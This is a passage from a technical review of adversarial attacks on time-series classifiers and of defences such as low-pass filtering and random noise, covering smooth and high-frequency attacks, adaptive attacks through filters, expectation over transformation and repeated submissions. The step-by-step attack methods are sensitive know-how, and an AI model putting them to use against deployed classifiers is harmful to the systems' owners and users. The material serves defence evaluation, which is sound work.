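Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison. A month after it came out, Dong, Li and colleagues (September 2024) wrote in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* that defences without a robustness guarantee often fall short as new attacks emerge. They meant such defences in general and did not retest this kind of noise or filtering.

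Han's study of May 2025 comes closest to a follow-up. It uses five alterations of the input: a noise layer, a smoothing layer, and three others that add noise to random time steps or set parts of the series to zero. Han reports results under attack only for combinations of these. One combination, the Shuffle Defence, randomly picks one alteration or none each time the network runs. It raised InceptionTime's accuracy under SWAP from 0.463 to 0.573 and under PGD from 0.437 to 0.543, but lowered its accuracy on clean series from 0.823 to 0.621.

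The other combination, the Average Defence, averages the outputs of six networks, one trained with each alteration and one with none. It reached 0.581 under SWAP and 0.559 under PGD, and its clean accuracy, 0.839, was higher than the undefended network's. Averaging alone might account for part of the improvement, but Han did not test this by averaging six networks trained without alterations.

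## Whether successful perturbations are in fact high-frequency

A low-pass filter undoes an attack only if the perturbation gets its effect from high-frequency components. Doubts that successful perturbations work this way began with research on images. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) controlled which frequencies a perturbation could contain and attacked the top-placed defences from a 2017 competition. Restricting the frequencies made the attacks more effective only when the low frequencies were kept. Networks trained on attacked images were roughly as vulnerable to these low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks, so their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high-frequency ones.

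Most of the evidence for time series comes from attacks designed either to avoid fast fluctuations or to use little else. If an attack succeeds without fast fluctuations, they aren't necessary, but ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD may still rely on them. Few researchers have directly measured how much these attacks do.

### Jagged curves can be slow

The jagged look of a perturbation says little about its frequencies. Take a square wave that switches between +0.1 and −0.1 and repeats every 40 time steps. Its Fourier series is

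$$r(t) = \frac{0.4}{\pi}\Big[\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{40} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin\tfrac{6\pi t}{40} + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin\tfrac{10\pi t}{40} + \dots\Big].$$

The first term accounts for about 81% of the squared ℓ2 norm, at a frequency of only 0.025, and the second accounts for another 9%, at 0.075. The high-frequency terms that form the sharp corners are weak. A Gaussian filter with $s = 1$ rounds off the corners but keeps about 99% of the first term's amplitude.

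FGSM can produce flat stretches or rapid oscillations, depending on how often the gradient changes sign along the series. This may be why some researchers complain of sawtooth patterns and others of square waves in the same attacks.

### An attack with a penalty on jumps

Pialla and colleagues tested whether an attack could do without the teeth. Their Smooth Gradient Method (SGM), which they first published in 2022, looks for the perturbation that minimises

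$$-\mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha \lVert r\rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}|,$$

where $f$ here stands for the network's output probabilities. The first two terms make up their gradient method, GM, and the third penalises every jump between neighbouring time steps. Pialla and colleagues set $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 1 and ran gradient descent from a random start.

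On a 500-step series, if a perturbation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the sizes of its jumps between consecutive steps add up to 99.8. The total is about 4 for a sine wave of height 0.1 that repeats every 50 steps, and 0.2 for a single step from −0.1 to +0.1. SGM therefore discourages repeated jumps but still allows a few abrupt ones. Most of the energy in a perturbation with only a few jumps lies at low frequencies, where a light filter has little effect.

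To compare attacks, Pialla and colleagues borrowed a measure of smoothness from the fitting of spline curves:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2.$$

A straight line scores 0, and lower scores mean smoother curves. The measure weights the squared amplitude of the wave at frequency $\nu$ by $16\sin^4(\pi\nu)$, which is about 1,700 times larger at a frequency of 0.5 than at 0.05. But doubling a perturbation also quadruples its score, so the ranking of attacks by smoothness is only a rough guide to frequency. On the UCR archive, SGM ranked as the smoothest attack and BIM as the least smooth. GM ranked as smoother with clipping than without because clipping makes the perturbation smaller, even though it also adds corners.

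Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime on all 128 datasets and found that SGM changed the predicted label about as often as BIM. Each did better on about half of the datasets, and BIM's perturbations had the larger ℓ2 norm on most datasets. SGM also succeeded slightly more often than Carlini–Wagner, with slightly smaller perturbations. These comparisons are loose because BIM's perturbations had a hard limit of 0.1 at each step, while SGM's were only penalised for size.

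The comparison with GM better isolates the effect of smoothness, because the two objectives differ only in the jump penalty. GM succeeded more often on almost all datasets, so jumps help an attacker, as the case for filtering assumes. But they account for only part of the success.

Pialla and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on two datasets, Beef and Car. The attack succeeded on fewer series as the penalty on jumps increased. They recommend tuning $\lambda$ for each dataset. SGM had particular trouble with datasets whose classes are far apart or whose series are smooth. The trouble with smooth series is consistent with the linear analysis of training with noise, in which the weights that are easiest to exploit belong to the weak, fast components.

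Smooth perturbations were only slightly harder for a network to detect than jagged ones. For each dataset, Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell original series from attacked ones, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50%. It was right 61.99% of the time for BIM, 56.50% for GM, 55.70% for Carlini–Wagner and 54.53% for SGM. Adding the jump penalty to GM lowered detection by only two points, less than the difference between GM and BIM, which are both jagged. The researchers think a deeper detector would do better. The difference was clearer by eye. In their example from Beef, the SGM perturbation had the largest ℓ2 norm of all the attacks but was the only one they couldn't notice.

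### Smooth attacks on heartbeats

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), a group largely at New York University, found that PGD left heartbeat recordings with square waves that no heart would plausibly produce. They built smoothness into the attack itself. *Nature Medicine* published their work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

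Their target was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition to classify single-lead recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), another rhythm or noise. The attack chooses a series $\theta$ and adds a smoothed version of it to the recording:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i.$$

Each $K_i$ is a Gaussian kernel between 5 and 19 time steps wide, and $*$ denotes the sliding weighted average. PGD adjusts $\theta$ to raise the loss at $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Unlike a method that computes a jagged perturbation and blurs it afterwards, this search accounts for the blurring and finds a perturbation that works in spite of it.

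The kernels determine which frequencies the attack can use. The recordings contain 300 readings per second, and at that rate the combined kernels keep about 79% of the height of a 10-hertz wave, 22% at 30 hertz and 5% at 75 hertz. So the attack can make little use of fast fluctuations. It still changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The preprint gives no success rate for ordinary PGD under the same limit, so the effect of smoothing on the success rate is unknown.

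Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared 250 attacked recordings with the originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, so they thought the attack had changed the diagnosis in only 1.4% of cases. They also tried to identify the attacked recording in each of 100 pairs per method. They succeeded 95% of the time with PGD but only 62% with the smoothed attack, where guessing would give 50%. The figures are approximate because there were only two judges, but the difference is large.

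The smooth perturbations also usually still worked after random changes. Han and colleagues added random noise to one perturbation, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version. Across the test set, the procedure still produced a successful attack for 87.6% of the recordings they had managed to attack. However, this is a weak test of the noise defence because the noise had a standard deviation of 5 against an attack limit of 10, and smoothing reduced it to about 1.5 before it reached the network.

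Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, attacked a 34-layer residual network on recordings from the same competition, aiming for a chosen wrong label each time. They penalised the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation, so constant shifts and steady ramps carry no penalty. The attack succeeded in 99.7% to 100% of cases for every pairing of true and target class, compared with 95% to 100% for the same attack with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty.

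The smoothness penalty evidently didn't reduce success here, although it did for SGM. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues set no hard limit on size and gave misclassification a heavy weight, so the attack could enlarge a smooth perturbation until it worked. Smoothness would then make the perturbations larger without lowering the success rate. Online participants nonetheless judged the smooth versions closer to the original than the ℓ2 versions in 81% of trials. Three cardiologists gave all the attacked recordings they saw the same diagnosis as the originals.

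### An attack built from fast fluctuations

Gu, Zhong and colleagues made the opposite choice in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*. They argue that the slow parts of existing attacks, such as the level shifts in a square wave, make them conspicuous, and that rapid oscillation is harder to see. Pialla and colleagues thought the teeth and spikes made an attack conspicuous. Both may be right, but for different data, since a small oscillation stands out on a smooth curve but can pass for measurement noise on a rough one.

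SFAttack first finds a shapelet for each class, which is a short stretch of series that best separates that class from the others. It then takes the gradient of a loss that pushes the series towards the most similar wrong class, and scales the gradient so that the part outside the shapelet has a tenth of the strength of the part inside. Next it applies the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform for real numbers, and sets the lowest quarter of the coefficients to zero. It transforms the rest back, restores the original size and takes a step. It takes ten such steps in all. In the units used here, removing the lowest quarter leaves only frequencies above 0.125, or waves that repeat at least once every 8 time steps.

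Gu and colleagues tested the attack on three UCR datasets (heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds) and three classifiers, which were InceptionTime, a temporal convolutional network, and MiniRocket, which feeds simple convolutional features to a linear classifier. The results below are for InceptionTime, and the success rate is the share of series it mislabels after the attack.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | ℓ2 norm | Low-frequency norm |
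|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | PGD | 84.09% | 14.78 | 5.81 |
| ECG | SGM | 82.09% | 15.77 | 5.17 |
| ECG | SFAttack | 82.60% | 13.25 | 2.41 |
| UWave | PGD | 76.23% | 17.75 | 6.05 |
| UWave | SGM | 75.61% | 22.97 | 5.53 |
| UWave | SFAttack | 75.44% | 13.61 | 2.86 |
| Phoneme | PGD | 87.13% | 5.70 | 1.32 |
| Phoneme | SGM | 84.89% | 5.84 | 1.44 |
| Phoneme | SFAttack | 89.54% | 4.74 | 0.62 |

SFAttack succeeded on 82.60% of the ECG series with its cosine step, which restricts the attack to fast fluctuations, and on 82.46% without it. The step reduced the low-frequency norm from 5.39 to 2.41. The low frequencies therefore contributed practically nothing to this attack's success on this dataset.

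Taken at face value, the norms are also evidence against Gu and colleagues' description of earlier attacks. Squaring the ratio of the last two columns gives the share of a perturbation's energy at low frequencies, which is 15% for PGD on ECG and 5% for PGD on Phoneme. The share is between about 3% and 15% across all three classifiers and all six earlier attacks. If "low" means the lowest quarter of frequencies, white noise would have 25% of its energy there, so these attacks would be mostly high-frequency, which is the assumption behind low-pass filtering.

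There are good reasons to doubt these numbers, although the success rates are easier to trust than the spectra. SGM shows about the same low-frequency share as PGD, which is hard to believe of an attack designed to avoid jumps. SFAttack should score zero if the measure used the same cutoff as the attack. Every reported ℓ2 norm is also at least 18 times the stated limit of 0.25, so the norms may be totals over several series or use another scale.

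Gu and colleagues didn't test SFAttack against filtering, noise or any other defence. A wide enough filter should remove most of its perturbation, provided the attacker computed the perturbation without the filter. A Gaussian filter with $s = 1$ isn't wide enough, because it keeps 73% of the height of a wave that repeats every 8 steps.

### Measured spectra

The clearest direct measurement is in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that identify how a radio transmitter has encoded its signal, using recordings of 128 time steps. The clean signals had most of their energy below a frequency of about 0.12, while the energy of FGSM and PGD perturbations was spread over a much wider range. A low-pass filter removed a larger share of the perturbation than of the signal when its cutoff was below 0.12, and about the same share of both when the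 cutoff was higher.

Perturbations spread over a wide range of frequencies are not necessarily high-frequency, and the filter accordingly gave only a small benefit. Averaged over the eleven signal types, it reduced the clean signal by 1.94 decibels and the perturbation by 2.47, leaving about 64% of the signal's power and 57% of the perturbation's. The results varied widely between types. For BPSK, 67% of the signal's power remained and 41% of the perturbation's. For single-sideband AM, the filter kept half of the perturbation's power but only about 10% of the signal's, so it damaged the signal far more than the attack did.

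Testing attacks on networks that filter their input gives a second kind of evidence, because it shows which frequencies an attack needs and not just which it contains. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues computed perturbations against an unfiltered network and tested them on networks trained with low-pass filtered recordings. On one-word speech commands, they set each attack's strength so that it succeeded about 40% of the time when the filter removed nothing. With cutoffs of 500 hertz or lower (a frequency of about 0.03 at this sampling rate), success rates fell below 20% for both FGSM and a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every recording.

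Coda and colleagues' own universal perturbation has a spectrum that matches the clean data, which is mostly low-frequency, and it still succeeded at least 32% of the time at every cutoff. On a second dataset, of electrical emissions from household devices, it averaged 82% across all cutoffs, while FGSM and the ordinary universal perturbation fell from about 70% to below 40%. Moving to a different network could by itself have weakened the attacks, but that should have affected both universal perturbations, and only the ordinary, more jagged one lost much of its effect. At least half of FGSM's success on these data thus seems to come from fast fluctuations. Without a filter, however, FGSM was a stronger attack for its size than the low-frequency perturbation.

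More recent work suggests that an attack's effect on the spectrum varies between datasets. *ReLATE+* (2025) uses Fourier and wavelet transforms to detect seven attacks on six multivariate datasets. The Fourier transform gives only the overall spectrum, while wavelets also record when a fluctuation occurs. Together, they correctly flagged fully attacked data in 40 of 42 combinations of dataset and attack. But the Fourier detector alone missed every attack on BasicMotions, a dataset of body movements, and raised false alarms on clean data.

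Other attacks select frequencies by optimisation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, search for a short segment of the series and a filter that strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within it. Their attack must change the label while keeping a second program's explanation of that label plausible. They argue that small independent changes at every time step work badly for this because they scatter the explanation over the whole series.

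### Why both kinds of attack succeed

A linear classifier shows how slow and fast attacks can both work on the same network. Suppose the attacker may use only the frequencies in some band $B$ and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be at most $\rho$. The most the attacker can move the margin is

$$\rho\,\lVert w_B\rVert_2,$$

where $w_B$ is the part of the classifier's weights that lies in that band. If the slow band holds a quarter of the squared weights, a slow attack can achieve half the effect of an unrestricted one, and a fast attack can achieve 87%. An input with a small margin falls to either. An input with a somewhat larger margin falls only to the fast attack or to a slow one that is up to twice the size.

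Fast fluctuations are efficient, but attacks can succeed without them. SGM succeeded somewhat less often than GM, and the high-frequency term in Li and colleagues' attack made successful perturbations smaller without lowering the success rate. Which frequencies appear in a perturbation depends mostly on what the attacker specifies. Han and colleagues' attack succeeded 74% of the time with almost no fast fluctuations, and Gu and colleagues' attack succeeded 83% of the time on other heartbeat data with almost no slow ones.

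The model matters too, since its weights determine how large a perturbation in each frequency band must be to change the output, but there is little evidence on this. The high-frequency term reduced perturbation size by broadly similar amounts on all five of Li and colleagues' undefended networks, which suggests that they share a sensitivity to high frequencies. Models for other tasks may behave differently. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting models as learning slow trends well and abrupt changes poorly.

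### Choosing a cutoff

The dataset matters most to the defender because it determines how low a filter's cutoff can be before the filter removes what distinguishes the classes. The table gives the share of a wave's amplitude that passes through Gaussian filters of three widths.

| Wave in the perturbation | $s = 1$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 8 steps (the slowest that SFAttack keeps) | 73% | 6% | under 0.1% |
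| Repeats every 10 steps (30 hertz in Han and colleagues' recordings) | 82% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Repeats every 30 steps (10 hertz in the same recordings) | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| Repeats every 50 steps (6 hertz) | 99% | 93% | 82% |

A filter with $s = 3$ would remove nearly all of SFAttack's perturbation but leave most of a smooth one like Han and colleagues'. A wider filter, with $s = 5$, still lets through more than half of a 10-hertz wave. The tall spike in a heartbeat occupies the same frequencies as the smooth perturbation. It lasts roughly a tenth of a second, or 30 steps at this sampling rate, so a filter wide enough to suppress the perturbation would also flatten the spike.

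Where the classes differ only in slow features, a low cutoff reduces accuracy only slightly and forces the attacker to use larger or slower perturbations. To choose the cutoff, a defender can train and test the classifier on clean recordings with progressively lower cutoffs and stop before accuracy drops. The defender has to check accuracy for each class separately, because an average can hide damage to one class. Zhang and colleagues' average figures look acceptable even for a filter that removes about 90% of the single-sideband signal.

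The cutoff must also account for the sampling rate, so a single kernel width can't suit every dataset in the UCR archive. Eight time steps last less than a thirtieth of a second in the heartbeat recordings used by Han and colleagues, but eight hours in an electricity series with hourly readings. A filter that removes eight-hour waves from the electricity series also removes much of the difference between a household's morning and evening use.

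## The case that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it

Filtering has looked best in tests where the attacker does not know about the defence. An attacker who does can treat the defence as the first layer of the network and attack the two together.

The case that an attacker who knows the defence can defeat most alterations of the input comes from image research. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the network's gradient was missing, wrong or random. The network still made the same errors, but standard attacks couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reported stronger attacks on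 thirteen newer defences. The designers of most of these had already tried adaptive attacks, but accuracy fell well below the published figures in every case.

### Attacking through a filter

With a filter in place, the attacker wants to raise $J(H(x+r), y)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

$$\nabla_r J(H(x+r), y) = H^\top \, \nabla_z J(z, y)\Big|_{z = H(x+r)}.$$

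The attacker filters the series, runs the network on the result, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by $H^\top$. A Gaussian filter gives equal weight to earlier and later values, so $H^\top = H$ and this multiplication filters the gradient. The attack's steps then consist mostly of slow fluctuations in the pass band, which reach the network almost unchanged. Neural network training software does this calculation automatically, so a filter adds almost no work for the attacker.

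A linear classifier with two components shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the filter. Suppose its weights are 1 for a slow component and 2 for a fast one, and the filter passes all of the slow component but only a tenth of the fast one. Without the filter, a perturbation with ℓ2 norm $\rho$ can move the margin by $2.24\rho$. An oblivious attacker puts twice as much into the fast component as into the slow one. The filter removes most of the fast part, so the margin moves by $0.63\rho$. An adaptive attacker uses the combined weights of the filter and classifier, 1 and 0.2, and moves the margin by $1.02\rho$. The filter therefore reduces the adaptive attack's effect by 54%, but a test with the oblivious attacker would show a 72% reduction.

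That reduction disappears if the network has learned during training to reverse the filter. With a fast weight of 20, the combined weights are again 1 and 2, and the best perturbation, now mostly fast, moves the margin by $2.24\rho$. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which frequencies matter, because the gradient through both layers already accounts for this.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns a slow wave into a square one. A light filter removes little from a slow square wave except the corners, so this change does little to weaken the attack.

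*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-evaluates thirteen defences. The one closest to a low-pass filter computes the cosine transform of an image, keeps only the strongest coefficients and rebuilds the image from them. Its designers computed perturbations against a network without this step and found that adding the compression removed most of the perturbations' effect. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even when the attacker changed 55 pixels. The re-evaluation treated the compression as the network's first layer and ran an existing Carlini–Wagner attack on the combination. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network. These figures don't carry over directly to low-pass filters, which keep the lowest frequencies rather than the strongest. But several tests of low-pass filtering, like the original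 test of this defence, used an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

### Alterations without a useful gradient

Some alterations give the attacker no gradient to follow. Suppose the defender rounds each value of a normalised series to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change in a value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But rounding moves each value by at most 0.05, and much of a perturbation of ±0.1 remains afterwards.

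Athalye and colleagues get around this with an approximation for the backward pass, the stage at which the software computes gradients. If the alteration $p$ changes the series only slightly, so that $p(x) \approx x$, its derivative is roughly that of a function that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x J(p(x), y) \approx \nabla_z J(z, y)\Big|_{z = p(x)}.$$

Against a defence that rounds the series, the attacker runs the network on the rounded values and uses the resulting gradient as if there had been no rounding. Each step is slightly off, but many steps together still produce a successful perturbation. If the defence changes the input more than rounding does, the attacker needs a smooth function that approximates the defence, and uses it only to compute the gradient. In tests, using this substitute to compute the network's output as well worked much worse or not at all.

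This approximation defeated JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values. Two other defences replaced or reconstructed parts of the image at random, and against these the attack also averaged over random draws. The best of these defences had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests, and the attack reduced it to 0%.

For a low-pass filter, the approximation is unnecessary, and using it would lead an evaluator to overestimate the filter's strength. It leaves out $H^\top$, so the attack puts part of its perturbation into fluctuations that the filter then removes. In the two-component example, the resulting attack moves the margin by only $0.63\rho$, the same distance as the oblivious attack.

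Defenders sometimes replace a fixed filter with a network that learns to clean the input, but an attacker can mislead that network too. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), some attacked images contained more harmful noise after cleaning than before. A Gaussian filter, by contrast, doesn't amplify any frequency.

### Averaging over the noise

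The attacker doesn't know which noise the defender will draw, but usually knows or can guess its distribution. The sensible aim is then to raise the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_n[J(x+r+n, y)]$. Because the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on $r$, the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient:

$$\nabla_r\, \mathbb{E}_n\big[J(x+r+n, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_n\big[\nabla_r J(x+r+n, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_r J(x+r+n_j, y).$$

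This is expectation over transformation (EOT). The average over $k$ independent draws has an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each time step, so an error in the gradient matters only if it changes the sign. Suppose that the gradient at one time step varies between draws of the noise, with a roughly normal distribution, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single draw then gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to about 6%, and averaging 40 draws reduces it to less than 0.1%.

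The full attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random perturbation $r$ within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Draw $k$ new noise series with the defender's $\sigma$.
3. For each one, run the network on $x + r + n_j$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $r$. If the defender also filters the series, include the filter.
4. Average the $k$ gradients.
5. Move each value of $r$ by $\alpha$ according to the sign of the average, and clip it to $\pm\varepsilon$.
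6. Return to step 2 until the loss stops rising. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations in their attacks.
7. Test the finished perturbation on noise that played no part in the search.

EOT also changes where the attack stops. SWAP stops just past the decision boundary. With EOT, the expected loss keeps rising as more draws produce a wrong label, so the attack continues until nearly all draws are misclassified or it reaches the limit.

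Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros in a random position. Its designers thought an attack over a large number of these variations would be computationally impossible, and the strongest attack they tried left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced this to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network mislabelled the perturbed image ten times out of ten. Averaging 10 gradients per step was enough to get around another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

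The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker averages. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that blends each image with others chosen at random. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. An attack that instead averaged over the blends at every step lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without blending. Another defence deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15%.

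EOT fails if the attack optimises the wrong objective. A third defence in the same study detects attacks by adding noise to an input and flagging it if the network's scores change by an unusual amount. It caught most PGD attacks that used EOT, because they made the network abnormally confident. The re-evaluation instead combined EOT with a search for perturbations that made the network's scores match those for an ordinary image from another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector never caught it.

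### When one draw is enough

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that attackers can break many random defences without EOT. They repeated several published attacks with a single random draw per step, using more and smaller steps where necessary. Against random resizing and padding, an attack using 200 gradients succeeded 100% of the time, as did one using 30,000 gradients with EOT. Against the noise-based detector, an attack using 4,000 single-draw gradients succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the same number of gradients with EOT.

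An attacker who takes small steps gets much of the averaging without doing it separately. Ten small steps, each with new noise, move the perturbation about as far as one step ten times as long, and errors in different directions partly cancel.

EOT became useful when the noise was strong. Gao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 16 times the attacker's perturbation limit. Each attack computed 1,000 gradients per image. EOT with ten noise draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for ordinary PGD, which used one draw. When the noise was about 8 times the limit, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for enough steps.

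Han's noise for time series was only three times the attacker's limit. If the comparison holds for such different data, an attacker who takes many steps with one noise draw per step might do nearly as well as one using EOT. Single-draw attacks may therefore have distorted Li and colleagues' results for noise less than it first appears, provided that the attacks ran for enough steps.

### Training away the protection

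A network that hasn't trained with noise often makes mistakes when a defender adds noise to its inputs. Training on noisy inputs solves this by making the network's output depend less on the noise, but Gao and colleagues argue that it also removes the protection. If noise no longer changes the output at all, the network gives attacked inputs the same wrong labels it would give them without noise.

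They prove a version of this for a classifier whose input is a single value $x$. In one class, $x$ is normally distributed around +1, in the other around −1, and the standard deviation is 1 in both. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$, and an attacker can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. The defence adds normal noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, which both shifts and scatters the values. Training teaches the classifier to subtract the shift, and a majority vote over many draws cancels the scatter. The defended classifier then returns the sign of $x$, just as the undefended one does.

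The figures below follow from their formulas with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Correct both before and under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no training | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, with training | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, training and a vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

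Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which leaves out the 29% of cases that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Noise without training looks best by this measure. In the last column, noise never increases the share of cases that stay correct, and noise without a vote reduces it.

Experiments on photographs in ten classes showed the same pattern. Targeted attacks almost never worked against strong noise when the network had no extra training, but they worked much more often once it had trained on noisy images. When the defence applied up to six random transformations, training raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

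These experiments compare a noisy network before and after training, so they don't settle whether a network trained with noise is harder to attack than one that never encountered noise. In the linear analysis, training with noise helped by shrinking the weights on weak, fast components, which a classifier with a single input value doesn't have. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* offers some evidence that training can help by itself. The researchers attacked the network behind the pixel-deleting defence without the deletion step and couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. A defender who gets this benefit from training could leave out the noise at classification and probably lose little.

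### Trying again until it works

Random defences have another weakness, which doesn't require a better perturbation. Suppose a perturbation fools the network on 20% of noise draws. An attacker who submits the same series ten times, with new noise each time, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker only needs to see the label each time. If the network is right with probability $p$ on one draw, it is right on all $N$ draws with probability $p^N$.

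A 20% success rate across a dataset doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by resubmitting the same perturbed series. Ten attempts raise the rate to 89% if every series fools the network on a fifth of noise draws, but the rate stays at 20% if a fifth of the series always fool it and the rest never do. An evaluation therefore needs to report success rates for individual series or test repeated submissions directly.

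An attacker can fool a randomised classifier without perturbing the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes one that mislabelled ordinary test images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could fool it by resubmitting the same image. Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a classifier that labels a small photograph by voting over noisy copies of it. Adding more copies to each vote made the label more stable, but even with 100 copies, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

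A defender can fix the random seed to add the same noise every time, so that the same series always receives the same label. But if the defence uses only one noisy copy, an attacker who knows the seed faces an ordinary network with a known constant added to its input, and doesn't need to average over random draws. Making the seed depend on the series doesn't solve the problem either, because changing one reading slightly would produce a new draw.

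Lucas and colleagues found that PGD did equally well against fixed and fresh noise when the classifier voted over at least about five noisy copies of the input. They conclude that the practical benefit came from combining several copies, not from the randomness. However, fixing a known seed invalidates the mathematical guarantee that such a vote can otherwise provide.

Their results for a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a generative model are less clear-cut. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns. Two patterns are unlikely to make a network much more robust than one, so some of the difference between those two results may come from attacks that computed a gradient under one pattern and were then run against the other.

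Limiting the number of submissions also reduces the risk. The attacker in the 20% example succeeds 49% of the time with three attempts and 20% with one. Everyone who might be working together has to share a single limit, since ten people with one attempt each have the same chance of success as one person with ten.

### How to test a defence fairly

With a random defence, the success rate depends heavily on the counting rule. If a perturbation works on half of all draws, it works ten times out of ten with a probability of 0.1% and at least once in ten with a probability of 99.9%. *Stochastic Security* avoids the choice by judging the averaged output,

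$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[f(x+n)\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the network's scores. $F$ gives one fixed answer for each series even though every draw is random. Researchers had typically used a single draw or the 10 to 30 draws of the EOT attack, which can be too few to estimate $F$ reliably, so an attack may look successful by luck. The averaged output is the right standard for a system that averages. If a system classifies each series from a single draw, the evaluator also has to report the chance of an error over repeated submissions.

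Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence has only disrupted the search for a perturbation:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random guesses within the limit find errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Success doesn't rise with $\varepsilon$, or stays below 100% when there is no limit at all.

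These checks take little compute for most time series, which have far fewer values than photographs. An evaluator can, for example, rerun PGD with larger and larger limits until the perturbation is as large as the series. If many attempts still fail then, the attack is faulty.

Too few iterations, like a weak gradient, can make a defence look stronger than it is. One ensemble in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* kept 48% accuracy against ten-iteration attacks. Larger steps and 250 iterations lowered this to 10%, and repeated runs with a second type of attack lowered it to 0%. According to the study, tests with oblivious attackers are only a basic check. An adaptive attack should normally do much better than an oblivious one, and similar results suggest that the adaptive attack was poorly designed.

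Lucas and colleagues recommend also testing every random defence with its noise fixed. Evaluators can then search for errors without randomness changing the network's answers between attempts. If the fixed version is much easier to fool, the randomness may have hidden a weakness from the attack.

### What the attacker may lack

Defenders can reply that few attackers have the network's weights, unlimited attempts and plenty of time. Gao and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept part of this. They write that random alterations make attacks harder for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the defence, and slides by Gao repeat the point for black-box attacks. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) also cites evidence that random defences work against attackers with little or partial knowledge but fail against those with full access.

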